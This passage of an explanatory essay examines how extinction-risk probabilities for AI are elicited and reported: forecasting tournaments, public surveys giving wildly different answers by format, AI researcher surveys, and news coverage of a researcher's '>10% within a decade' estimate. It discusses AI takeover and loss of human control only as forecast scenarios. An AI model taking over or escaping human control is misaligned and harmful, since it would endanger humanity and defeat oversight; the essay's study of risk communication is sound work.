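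Wells's subheading was "AI will probably kill most of us". The figures from Monday's lecture don't support "probably". Christiano thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during a takeover or soon after. Even if that meant an 80% chance that most people would die if AI took over, a 50% chance of takeover would make the overall chance 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. He could have made his opening sentence much harder to misread by including the 50% chance and its condition: "If companies keep developing AI as fast as they can, I think there's about a 50% chance that it takes over within three years."

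## How people judge very small chances

Most people have some feeling for Christiano's figures of 10% and 50%. They have much less practice with chances below 1%, where some estimates of extinction risk lie. In 2022 researchers asked the same group of people about the chance of extinction in two ways, and the second answers were hundreds of thousands of times lower than the first.

### One public, two answers

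The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Superforecasters and experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war and disease, and tried to change each other's minds. For comparison, the institute put the same questions to 912 college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 2% for AI and 5% for all causes together.

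The institute then went back to the same people and showed them the known chances of ten other events, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in their life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). People then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" of human extinction by 2100. The median answer fell to 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

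These are the medians for 2100, with those of the tournament's own participants. The expected deaths assume a population of 8 billion.

| Who answered, and how | Extinction by AI | Expected deaths from AI | Extinction from any cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, as a percentage | 2% | 160 million | 5% |
| Public, as odds | 1 in 30 million | about 270 | 1 in 15 million |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 30 million | 1% |
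| Experts | 3% | 240 million | 6% |

The public's first answer implies an expected loss of 160 million lives, which is 600,000 times the loss implied by their second answer, about the number of deaths in the crash of one large airliner. At $2.2 million per life, the value implied by AIRO's thresholds, halving the risk is worth about $176 trillion on the first answer and $290 million on the second, so a government that wanted to follow public opinion could use this survey to justify almost any budget.

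### Which answer did people mean?

One explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. People who have read about the chances of lightning and of a newborn becoming president have tiny numbers in mind, and both of their median estimates were within a factor of three of the figure in the president example.

The percentage question may have had the opposite problem, because people usually answer such questions in whole numbers, and the lowest whole number above zero is 1%. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely will probably say 1%, 2% or 5%, much as someone with no idea says 50%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people who give a low number often can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000.

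Karger gives Lina Khan's 15% as an example. In his paraphrase, a New York Times journalist asked Khan for the chance that AI causes human extinction, and she answered that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk. When the journalist asked whether that meant zero, Khan said it was not zero, maybe 15%. With 8 billion people alive, a 15% chance of extinction means 1.2 billion expected deaths. Khan seems to have picked a number from the lower part of the percentage scale, where 15% looks small.

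People may also have used the reference list to say "very unlikely" without having a number in mind. The institute looked into this by running another survey without the lowest reference probabilities, and several people chose the lowest one left. Karger isn't sure whether they were badly calibrated or only wanted to say the risk was very low. If they only wanted to say that, their answers depended mostly on how low the researchers' list went.

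The odds people gave are very hard to defend, which is a reason to doubt that they were people's real opinion and the percentages a mistake. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes alone, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at 0.0043%, or about 1 in 23,000. The public's 1 in 15 million covers those causes plus AI, nuclear war and engineered diseases, but is about 650 times lower. The superforecasters' figure is a judgement, but a rough calculation gives a similar result. Mammal species typically last about a million years, which would make the chance of extinction over 78 years roughly 1 in 13,000.

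The odds for AI look just as strange when converted to a yearly risk. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, 1 in 30 million is about 1 in 2.3 billion a year. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, puts an American's yearly chance of dying in an earthquake at 1 in 9 million, about 260 times higher. I doubt many people who had just said 2% believed the risk from AI was that much lower than the risk from earthquakes.

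Respondents to the public survey also estimated when humanity would go extinct, and their median answer was the year 2500. If they meant that extinction was as likely as not by then, and if the risk is the same every year, the chance of extinction by 2100 is 1 − 0.5^(78/478), or about 11%. This figure is uncertain because 2500 is a round number that may be only a loose guess, and people may expect most of the danger to come later. Still, 11% is only about twice 5%, while 1 in 15 million is far smaller than both.

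The survey can't show what caused the drop, because the second question both added the reference probabilities and switched from percentages to odds. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested a way to separate these causes. One group would see the rare events as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%. Another would answer in odds after seeing only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five. The examples would be responsible if only the first group gave tiny answers, and the odds format would be responsible if only the second group did.

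### What the forecasters' medians are worth

The public's percentages were between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger's first thought was that the Forecasting Research Institute could have just asked random people on the internet. But the public had much less forecasting skill. The institute later found that on the tournament's short-run questions, the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the third percentile. The extinction figures may have been similar simply because people in all three groups were choosing numbers that felt small.

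The tournament also used an unusual definition of "extinction", which was fewer than 5,000 people left, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. A disaster with a few thousand survivors would count, even though RAND's researchers thought a group that size might be able to rebuild the species.

Few participants changed their minds, despite months of arguing and the chance to earn money by arguing well. The AI forecasts were a partial exception. In their first private answers, the experts put the chance of extinction by AI at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, these figures had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger doesn't put much weight on the change, because participants discussed their forecasts with each other and were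 all reading the same news.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants were mostly looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. People find this easier when nobody can prove them wrong for decades. In support of this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long-range risk.

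The experts weren't a representative sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that treats extinction risk as a priority, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out before the end.

The medians are best treated as a record of what these groups thought in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The tournament questions that have been answered since then don't show which group to believe about extinction.

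The superforecasters' earlier record is also of little help with chances this small. Critics, including Nassim Taleb, accused the superforecasting programme of claiming to measure extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that this was never the goal. They had wanted to help intelligence analysts, so they needed questions that would resolve quickly. The good results come from events that forecasters considered between 10% and 90% likely, and it is unclear how much the same skills help with rare ones.

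When Karger described the public survey in 2024, the institute had not yet tested the reference probabilities on superforecasters or experts. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on these groups, because most of the experts had already thought carefully about their views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems right, but even a much smaller effect could matter. A thousandfold drop, though far smaller than the public's, would turn the experts' 3% into 1 in 33,000.

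### Overweighting small chances, or ignoring them

Psychologists and economists have also studied how people make decisions about small chances, usually with gambles. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 72 people to imagine choosing between 5 Israeli pounds for certain and a 0.1% chance of 5,000. Both options are worth 5 on average, and 72% chose the gamble. When the choice was between losses, 83% preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000. In both cases, most people gave the 0.1% chance extra weight when they decided, as if it were bigger than it is. They could do this without overestimating the chance, since Kahneman and Tversky had told them the exact probability.

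In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to the choices of 25 students. For losses, the weight given to a probability p was

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

A 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4%, and a 10% chance gets about 17%, so a tenfold rise in probability raises the weight only about fourfold. If people treat extinction like these gambles, an expert who says 10% will alarm them more than one who says 1%, but much less than ten times as much. The students were gambling with modest sums at chances of 1% or more, so the formula is a poor guide to how people judge a chance of 1 in 30 million.

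*Cognitive uncertainty*, a study in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, attributes the pattern to people's doubts about their own judgement. People who are unsure how to interpret a probability act as if they had moved it towards the answer they would give if they knew nothing, which might be 50% when there are two possible outcomes. Someone who starts at 1 in 30 million and moves just 4% of the way to 50% ends up at 2%. These are the public's two answers about AI, but nobody has shown that this is how people got from one to the other.

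Estimates of small chances also come out too high for a purely arithmetical reason, which *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls an end-of-scale effect. If the true chance is 0.1%, a guess can be at most 0.1 percentage points too low, but it can easily be 10 or 20 points too high. Suppose nine people correctly say 0.1% and a tenth says 10%. Their average is 1.09%, more than ten times too high, but their median is still 0.1%. A few careless answers therefore can't explain the public's median of 2%, because at least half of the sample must have answered 2% or more.

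Other people treat a small chance as no chance. Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1979 that people may ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight. Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey found both responses in a laboratory experiment published in 1993. They had people bid for insurance against losing money. When the chance of a loss was 1%, some people bid nothing, while others bid far more than the expected loss. Few bid close to the expected loss, so an average bid would have represented almost none of the participants.

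A warning about a 1% chance of extinction could divide an audience in the same way. Some listeners would take it to mean that extinction won't happen, and others that it might. Repeating the figure wouldn't resolve their disagreement, because both groups already accept that the chance is 1%.

Breaking the risk into parts can also make it seem smaller. People judge an outcome less likely after they learn the probability of each separate way it could happen. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers had produced much of the effect. They suspected that people were misinterpreting the numbers, and ran six more experiments to test this. People could easily make the same mistake with extinction. If an expert describes ten ways AI could kill everyone, each with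 a 1% chance, and only one of them can happen, the total is 10%, but a listener who hears "1%" ten times may remember the risk as 1%.

### When the outcome is frightening

Fear can make people think less about how likely something is, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called probability neglect. In an experiment published in 2001, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked some students how much they would pay to avoid a possible electric shock, painful but not dangerous, and others how much they would pay to avoid possibly losing $20. These were the median answers.

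| What they would avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the chance went from 1% to 99%, the amount people would pay to avoid the loss rose eighteenfold, while the amount they would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half. People seem to have paid mainly to stop thinking about the shock, so it didn't matter much how likely it was.

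People might ignore the probability of extinction even more than that of an electric shock, because extinction is worse. If they do, an expert who thinks the chance is 0.1% can't rely on the figure to keep listeners calm, and an expert who thinks it is 50% gains little by saying so. But extinction may be too abstract to frighten people as much as a shock, which they can easily imagine. The experiment also used imaginary shocks and small sums of money, such as $20, so it doesn't show whether people would ignore the probability of extinction.

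Charts might help people take notice of the probability. Heard and Rakow (2022) tested this idea in two studies, with 85 and 100 people, in *Examining Insensitivity to Probability in Evidence-Based Communication of Relative Risks*. Earlier theories of how people evaluate numbers and recognise patterns had suggested that graphics would reduce insensitivity to probability. Extinction risk would be harder to chart because the chances can be so small. A grid of a thousand dots can show 0.1% as one coloured dot, but showing 1 in 30 million would take 30,000 such grids with a single coloured dot among them.

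### How "1 in X" differs from a percentage

The same chance can seem larger or smaller depending on how someone writes it. One reader of the institute's announcement thought "0.1%" sounded like a low estimate of extinction risk and "1 in a thousand" like a high one. Another reader had the opposite intuition.

Medical research partly supports the idea that a chance seems larger when written as "1 in X". Stefania Pighin and colleagues reported in 2011 that people found a medical risk larger and more alarming when it was written as "1 in 200" than as "5 in 1,000". Miroslav Sirota and colleagues repeated the work in 2014 and concluded that the effect was real but smaller than it had first appeared. These studies compared two kinds of ratio, so they don't directly show how "1 in X" compares with a percentage.

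If "1 in X" makes a chance sound larger, people who want to describe a tiny risk have to choose a bigger X to compensate. That would lower the public's estimates, as happened, but the effect is too small to explain a 600,000-fold drop.

Confusion may have contributed too, because a larger X in "1 in X" means a smaller risk, and many people get this backwards. In 1999 David Grimes and Gillian Snively asked 633 women at clinics which of two risks was greater. When the risks were written as 2.6 and 8.9 per 1,000, 73% answered correctly, but only 56% did when the same risks were written as 1 in 384 and 1 in 112.

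Asking people to fill in the X in "1 in X" also makes it easy for them to give extremely low answers. One extra zero turns 1 in 3 million into 1 in 30 million, and people can add as many zeros as they like. To give that answer on a percentage scale, they would have to type 0.0000033%, which hardly anyone would think of doing. Experts comparing several small risks should give them all out of the same number, such as 1 in 10,000 and 50 in 10,000, so that a bigger first number means a bigger risk.

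### Asking better questions

Percentages work well for many ordinary questions. Bruine de Bruin and Carman point out that older Americans' average estimates of their own chances of survival are very close to the official life tables, and vary with smoking and illness as they should. Problems arise mostly near 0% and 100%.

In 2011, Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Jürgen Maurer published a partial remedy for risks below 1%. They asked people for their chance of catching swine flu, and of dying from it if they caught it, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Anyone who answered between 0% and 1% got a second question with more options in that range. Fewer people then said 0%, and the revised answers better predicted their attitudes and behaviour. So some people who answer 0% are only rounding down. The method wouldn't have caught the main problem in the extinction survey, though, because someone who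 said 2% would not have seen the second question.

A survey could instead ask everyone to choose a rough range first, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then a number within it. People wouldn't need to know anything about lightning to answer. The survey could also show them what their answers implied, for instance that they had rated extinction by AI as less likely than their own death in an earthquake this year, and let them revise.

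Researchers can test these methods on questions with known answers, so they don't have to wait until 2100 to check the forecasts. Karger asked Rodriguez to guess the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and suggested doing the same for lightning and falling fridges. Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment of this kind in 2024. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up. In September 2025 the institute still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as forthcoming work.

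The right reference probabilities bring people's estimates of deaths from bee stings closer to the recorded number, but the same method might fail for extinction. The chance of extinction isn't known, and a list of rare accidents may pull people's estimates towards a number that has nothing to do with AI. Newspaper readers are also in a different position from people in a survey, because they already have the expert's figure. The list might help them understand that figure, or it might lead them to think that anything called a small chance is about as unlikely as being struck by lightning.

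We also don't know whether the numbers people give affect the policies they want. Karger thinks their views about policy might vary a lot with the form of the question, or not at all. An experiment could have one random group estimate the risk as a percentage and another estimate it in odds after seeing the reference list, then ask both how much the government should spend on reducing it. If both groups chose about the same amount, the 600,000-fold gap between their estimates would matter much less to a government than it seems to.

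## What happens to a probability in the news

Most people learn of an expert's probability from a news report, and the figure has often changed by the time it reaches them. Two warnings about AI are documented well enough to trace from the original words to the news reports. One is a series of surveys of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, and the other is Evan Hubinger's post of September 2026. Each version can be scored on the six parts of a complete warning: the event, the deadline, the conditions, whose estimate it is, how much others disagree, and what the estimate is based on.

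### How 162 answers became "half of AI researchers"

In the summer of 2022, AI Impacts wrote to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. About 17% of them, or 738 people, took part. To keep the survey short, the organisers put many of the questions to only a random part of the sample. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 149 people gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another 162 gave a probability that this would happen because humans couldn't control advanced AI. The median answer was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second.

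A median of 10% means that at least half of those 162 people answered 10% or more. In March 2023 Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin used this result in a New York Times essay that compared AI to an unsafe aeroplane. They wrote that the survey had covered over 700 researchers and that half of those surveyed put the chance at 10% or greater. They kept the words about disempowerment, but the figure of over 700 was for the whole survey, and only 162 people had answered this question. Other people shortened the claim to "half of AI researchers". That half was about 81 people, or 11% of those who took part and roughly 2% of those invited.

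The small sample mattered less than this suggests, and "about half of the researchers who answered" was a fair description. The organisers had chosen the 162 people at random from their respondents, so the margin of error was only about 8 percentage points either way. A separate question about the long-run effects of advanced AI went to far more people, and 48% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. When 661 people answered the question about control in 2023, the median was again 10%.

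The choice of question affected the claim more. The other extinction question had a median answer of 5%. That question was broader, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so its median should have been at least as high. Each researcher saw only one version, so no individual was being inconsistent. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Reporting only "half" also left out the quarter of researchers who had put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%.

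### What 2,778 researchers answered

For the next survey, in October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals and offered them $50 to take part. It received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results two years later. The organisers added a third extinction question, identical to the first except that it ended "within the next 100 years". They also asked everyone the general question, telling them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

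| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

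The organisers report in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions of the extinction question and 97% answered the general question. They are replying to critics who sometimes complain that only a fraction of respondents answered the extinction questions. The complaint is reasonable if someone cites all 2,778 respondents for a single version, but it is not evidence that people skipped the subject.

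Even the paper is inconsistent about what the last column means. Its abstract describes the people who gave "at least" a 10% chance, but a later passage describes the same people as giving a "greater than 10%" chance. The second wording can't be right for the question about control, because the median was exactly 10%, and it would have been higher if 51% of people had answered more than 10%. Many people answer in round numbers, so the choice between "at least" and "more than" can change whether a large share of a sample is counted.

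Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome also fell, from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5%, where it had been since 2016.

### The headlines of January 2024

A median is hard to fit in a headline. A median of 5% means that half the researchers gave 5% or more and half gave 5% or less, but an editor with room for ten words will write that researchers think the chance is 5%. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines about the survey in early January 2024 were all variations on that claim.

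Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that a majority of researchers "thought there was a 5% chance" of an existential threat, when the majority had given a chance of *at least* 5%. It also reported that nearly 58% "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences". That 58% included anyone who gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, even if they gave the other 95% to good ones. Nearly half of the people who expected AI to do more good than harm were in this group, and they would probably be surprised by Semafor's description of their view.

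Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opened by reporting a 5% chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The question about losing control had a median answer of 10%, twice the figure Gizmodo gave. Gizmodo also reported that about half of the optimists gave extinction a "non-zero" chance, when they had given extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. It did quote the researchers' caveat that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth".

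Another report that month turned the 5% median into 5% of researchers, the same confusion as with the rain forecast. Suppose a hundred researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5%. The median is 5%, and all of them think extinction is possible, though none expects it. A reader told "5% of researchers" would conclude that 95 of them weren't worried.

| Part of the warning | Grace and colleagues | Semafor | Gizmodo |
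|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | "Wipe out humanity"; "existential threat" | Extinction |
| Deadline | 100 years in one version, none in the others | None | None |
| Conditions | Very capable machines exist, in the general question | None | None |
| Whose estimate | The median respondent's | "A majority" | The survey's |
| Disagreement | The spread of answers | Outside critics, but not the spread | Optimists and pessimists, with the optimists' figure too low |
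| Basis | Educated guesses | Not given | Educated guesses |

Neither outlet mentioned that the average had fallen since 2022. The headline "AI researchers less worried about extinction than last year" would have been accurate for the general question and given readers a very different impression.

### Was the survey itself slanted?

Scientific American collected objections from several AI researchers who thought the problem lay in the survey rather than the reporting. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many took the "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that machines would outperform humans at everything, which not all researchers expect. Almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

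The assumption doesn't seem to have raised the figures. Only the general question included it, and that question had the lowest share of people giving 10% or more. The three extinction questions let respondents allow for the chance that nobody ever builds such machines, and their shares were higher.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and later regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would kill anyone, what it would be capable of or when. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that busy senior people were less likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the answers, but they can't know what people at the omitted conferences would have said.

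AI Impacts has received funding from backers of effective altruism, and other critics thought this might have influenced its survey questions. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. She also thinks it is worth having at least one survey that asks researchers directly whether they are worried.

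The FAQ gives a fuller answer to the objection that worried people were more likely to take part. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end of the survey, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

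It is hard to attribute the 5% median to worried volunteers. The best evidence is that respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought also had a median of 5%. They had talked about it a few times at most, so fear of extinction is unlikely to have been their reason for filling in the form. However, 85% of those invited never replied, and nobody knows their views.

But that defence also strengthens a different objection. If people who have hardly thought about a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answers may not reflect much expertise. Dietterich doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis", and nobody asked them to explain their figures. AI Impacts largely concedes this and treats the answers as rough guesses, useful for the narrower purpose of disproving the frequent claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction.

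AI Impacts also considers whether a researcher's "5%" might really mean something like one in a million, since the public's answers changed so much after people read about lightning. It replies that someone with a guess that low would type 0% or 1%, and that many researchers gave figures well above 5%, which can't all stand for tiny numbers. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers. These are good reasons to think researchers' figures are more stable than the public's, but nobody had tested this by giving researchers the lightning list.

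Scientific American's own headline has the same kind of problem as the ones it criticised. The headline presented exaggeration as a fact, although the subheading suggested only that the survey "may have been biased". Critics in the article gave reasons to suspect bias, but none of them had measured any exaggeration.

### Hubinger's post and the follow-ups

The second case began on 8 September 2026, when Evan Hubinger replied on X to the resignation of Jacob Coxon. He wrote "we" about the belief that AI could kill all humans but "I personally" about the probability, ">10% within the next decade". He ended by admitting that Anthropic, though trying its best, had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one.

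Two news sites carried his later comments about the low risk from existing models and the danger from self-improving ones. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reprints the opening of the BBC's report, and *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%* is a brief item on the Chinese technology site TMTPost.

These additions matter because someone who read only the first post could reasonably think that today's chatbots have a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. But anyone could copy the first post accurately and in full without including the clarification.

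### "More than 10%", "10%" or no number

Of ten headlines from the following days, not a random sample, five kept "more than 10%" or "over 10%", two rounded it to 10%, and three gave no number. Only four included the deadline.

Tom's Hardware had the fullest headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, which went on to give the ten-year timeframe and attribute the claim to an Anthropic safety researcher. TMTPost's headline also included all of this. The subheading at Tom's Hardware compared the figure to the New York Jets' chances of reaching the playoffs. The comparison was a joke, but it also gave readers a reference probability, which may have helped American football fans more than a decimal would. The article opened less accurately, with the claim that Hubinger had "reassured the public" that Anthropic was "trying its best". In the post, those words introduce the admission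 that Anthropic has no plan.

Fox Business published three versions of the estimate on the page for McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. The headline included the decade. The page title, which appears in the browser tab, was "Senior Anthropic official admits AI extinction risk is greater than 10 percent". It left out the decade, and the word "admits" made one man's estimate sound like a fact that the company had been keeping quiet. The short summary kept the decade but replaced the number with "could wipe out humanity". Readers who saw only one of these lines, in a search result or a friend's post, would learn different things depending on which one it was.

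CBS News left the deadline out of its headline but gave it in the first sentence. When the link-sharing site Drudge Retort passed the story on, it copied that sentence along with the headline, so readers who never opened the article could still see the complete figure. Other editors could easily take the same precaution.

Maxwell's headline rounded Hubinger's ">10%" to "10%", as did Monitor's *Anthropicov raziskovalec vidi 10-odstotno možnost, da nas bo umetna inteligenca pogubila* (2026), a Slovenian report. This turned the minimum he gave into a best estimate. Both outlets did tell readers that he considered the risk from current models low.

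The News International's *Anthropic researchers warn 'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) dropped the number and the deadline and attributed the warning to "researchers" instead of one researcher. The plural is more defensible than it looks, because Hubinger had written "we" about the belief that AI could kill everyone, and Coxon shared that belief. Only the number was Hubinger's alone. A more serious change came later in the article. Hubinger had written that Anthropic does not yet have a plan, but the article said that the broader industry lacks a "definitive, guaranteed plan". Having no plan is much worse than lacking a guaranteed one, which is normal for a difficult engineering project.

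Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* (2026) also had no number in its headline, which was about the two men and the "alarm" they had caused. Without a number, the "alarm" could be about a chance of any size.

### A careful report without a number in the headline

The last of the ten headlines, The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), didn't mention extinction, but the article included more parts of a complete warning than Hubinger's own post did. It explained that the 10% was a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that subjective probabilities of unprecedented events "are not measurements". It added that many serious researchers put the figure far lower, some at effectively zero.

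| Version | Event | Deadline | Conditions | Whose estimate | Disagreement | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's first post | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| BBC opening, on Slashdot | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Maxwell | Yes | Yes | Partly, and one added | Yes | No | No |
| The News International | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| The Next Web | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

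Reporters can add to a warning as well as leave things out. The BBC pointed out that Hubinger hadn't explained how AI might kill everyone, which at least lets readers know that something is missing. Every one of these articles included the deadline, even when the headline didn't. The losses in this case were mostly in headlines, but they still matter if most people read only those.

The Next Web was unusually careful about the number, but it also made mistakes. It called Hubinger an executive and described his statement as "unprompted", although he was replying to a colleague's resignation. It also dropped his hedge, reporting that Anthropic "is not on a path" to finding a plan. Hubinger had said "not *clearly* on track", which leaves open the possibility that Anthropic is on track and can't tell.

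### How "within the next decade" became "by 2030"

Shendruk gave the wrong date on a page that also quotes Hubinger's words correctly. The date probably came from Coxon, who had warned of extinction "by the end of the decade" without giving a probability. Anyone who remembered the two posts as one warning would combine Hubinger's number with Coxon's date into a claim neither of them made.

The News International's subheading put the chance of extinction at more than 10% "within the decade". Dropping the single word "next" makes the phrase ambiguous, since "the decade" could mean the ten years to 2036 or the 2020s. A speaker can prevent this by giving a year, as in "before the end of 2036", which is hard to shorten into the wrong date.

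Writers can report a warning accurately without sympathising with it. Gold disliked Hubinger's number as much as Shendruk did, but kept "greater than", the decade and the name of the person who said it. Gold thinks journalists take such figures for expert estimates. If so, they have no reason to explain what the figures are based on.

### Where the loss starts

Health research offers the best evidence on this because scientists usually publish a paper, their university issues a press release, and reporters write from both. In 2014 Petroc Sumner and colleagues at Cardiff University and elsewhere published a comparison of all three. They checked 462 press releases that 20 British universities had issued in 2011, and 668 news stories about the same studies, for claims that went beyond the papers.

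| Exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it, if the release did | News stories containing it, if the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers that goes beyond the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation presented as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Results in animals presented as results in humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration in the news was already in the universities' press releases, and reporters exaggerated much less often when the release was accurate. This doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration, since press officers and reporters may be tempted to exaggerate the same findings. Sumner and colleagues also found little evidence that exaggerated releases got more coverage, so press officers may lose no coverage by adding caveats.

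Exaggeration can start in the scientific paper itself, before anyone writes a press release. In 2012 Amélie Yavchitz and colleagues checked press releases about 70 medical trials for spin, meaning wording that made a treatment seem more beneficial than the results showed. They found it in 47% of the press releases, 51% of the news items and 40% of the conclusions in the scientists' own abstracts.

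Both AI cases partly fit this pattern. AI Impacts asked about extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" together because it was interested in any outcome that would amount to the end of humanity. It acknowledges in the FAQ that nobody can tell how much of the 5% is literal extinction, that some respondents mentioned other outcomes in written comments, and that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. Reporters could not have worked out a figure for extinction alone, because the organisers never asked for one.

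The same thing can happen with the word "catastrophic". In a July 2026 survey of 272 experts, the threshold for a catastrophic outcome included financial loss, so an expert who expected a catastrophe could have in mind a ruinous cyberattack that kills hardly anyone. The headline "experts fear AI catastrophe" would be accurate by the survey's definition, but nearly all readers would picture mass death. Survey organisers can avoid this by reporting deaths and financial losses separately.

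Hubinger posted directly to the public without a press office, so his post served as a press release. The two parts he left out, the disagreement and the basis, were also missing from three of the four news versions in the table. All four kept the parts he put in the same sentence as the number, which were the event, the deadline and the fact that the estimate was his. His clarification about current models was in a separate post, and none of the ten headlines mentioned it. If Coxon is right that senior staff soften their views for the press, some warnings lose information before anyone writes them down.

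In the two cases, the errors "by 2030", "admits" and "extinction" in place of "extinction or disempowerment" make the danger sound greater. Rounding "more than 10%" down to 10%, turning a median into "5% of researchers" and reporting the lack of a *guaranteed* plan make it sound smaller. Reporters and editors seem to have been simplifying more than exaggerating. An expert who understates a risk to offset press exaggeration could therefore leave people thinking the risk is smaller than it is.

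### How much AI news is about extinction?

Tracing two extinction stories from source to headline does not show how common such stories are. Researchers who have counted large numbers of articles describe AI coverage as mostly calm and mostly about subjects other than extinction.

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied New York Times coverage of AI over the thirty years to 2016 and found it consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, although worries about losing control of AI grew in the later years. Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues read 399 articles published in five large American newspapers between 2009 and 2018. The articles mentioned benefits more often than risks but discussed the risks more specifically. In Britain, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at the Reuters Institute examined 760 articles from 2018. Nearly 60% were about the industry's products, announcements and initiatives, and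 the team worried that journalists were relying too much on companies, not that they were frightening people.

All three studies end before ChatGPT's release. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins analysed 671 British headlines from the first months of 2023 and found that impending danger was a prominent theme. Headlines are more dramatic than the articles beneath them, so some of the contrast with the earlier studies may come from the choice to study headlines.

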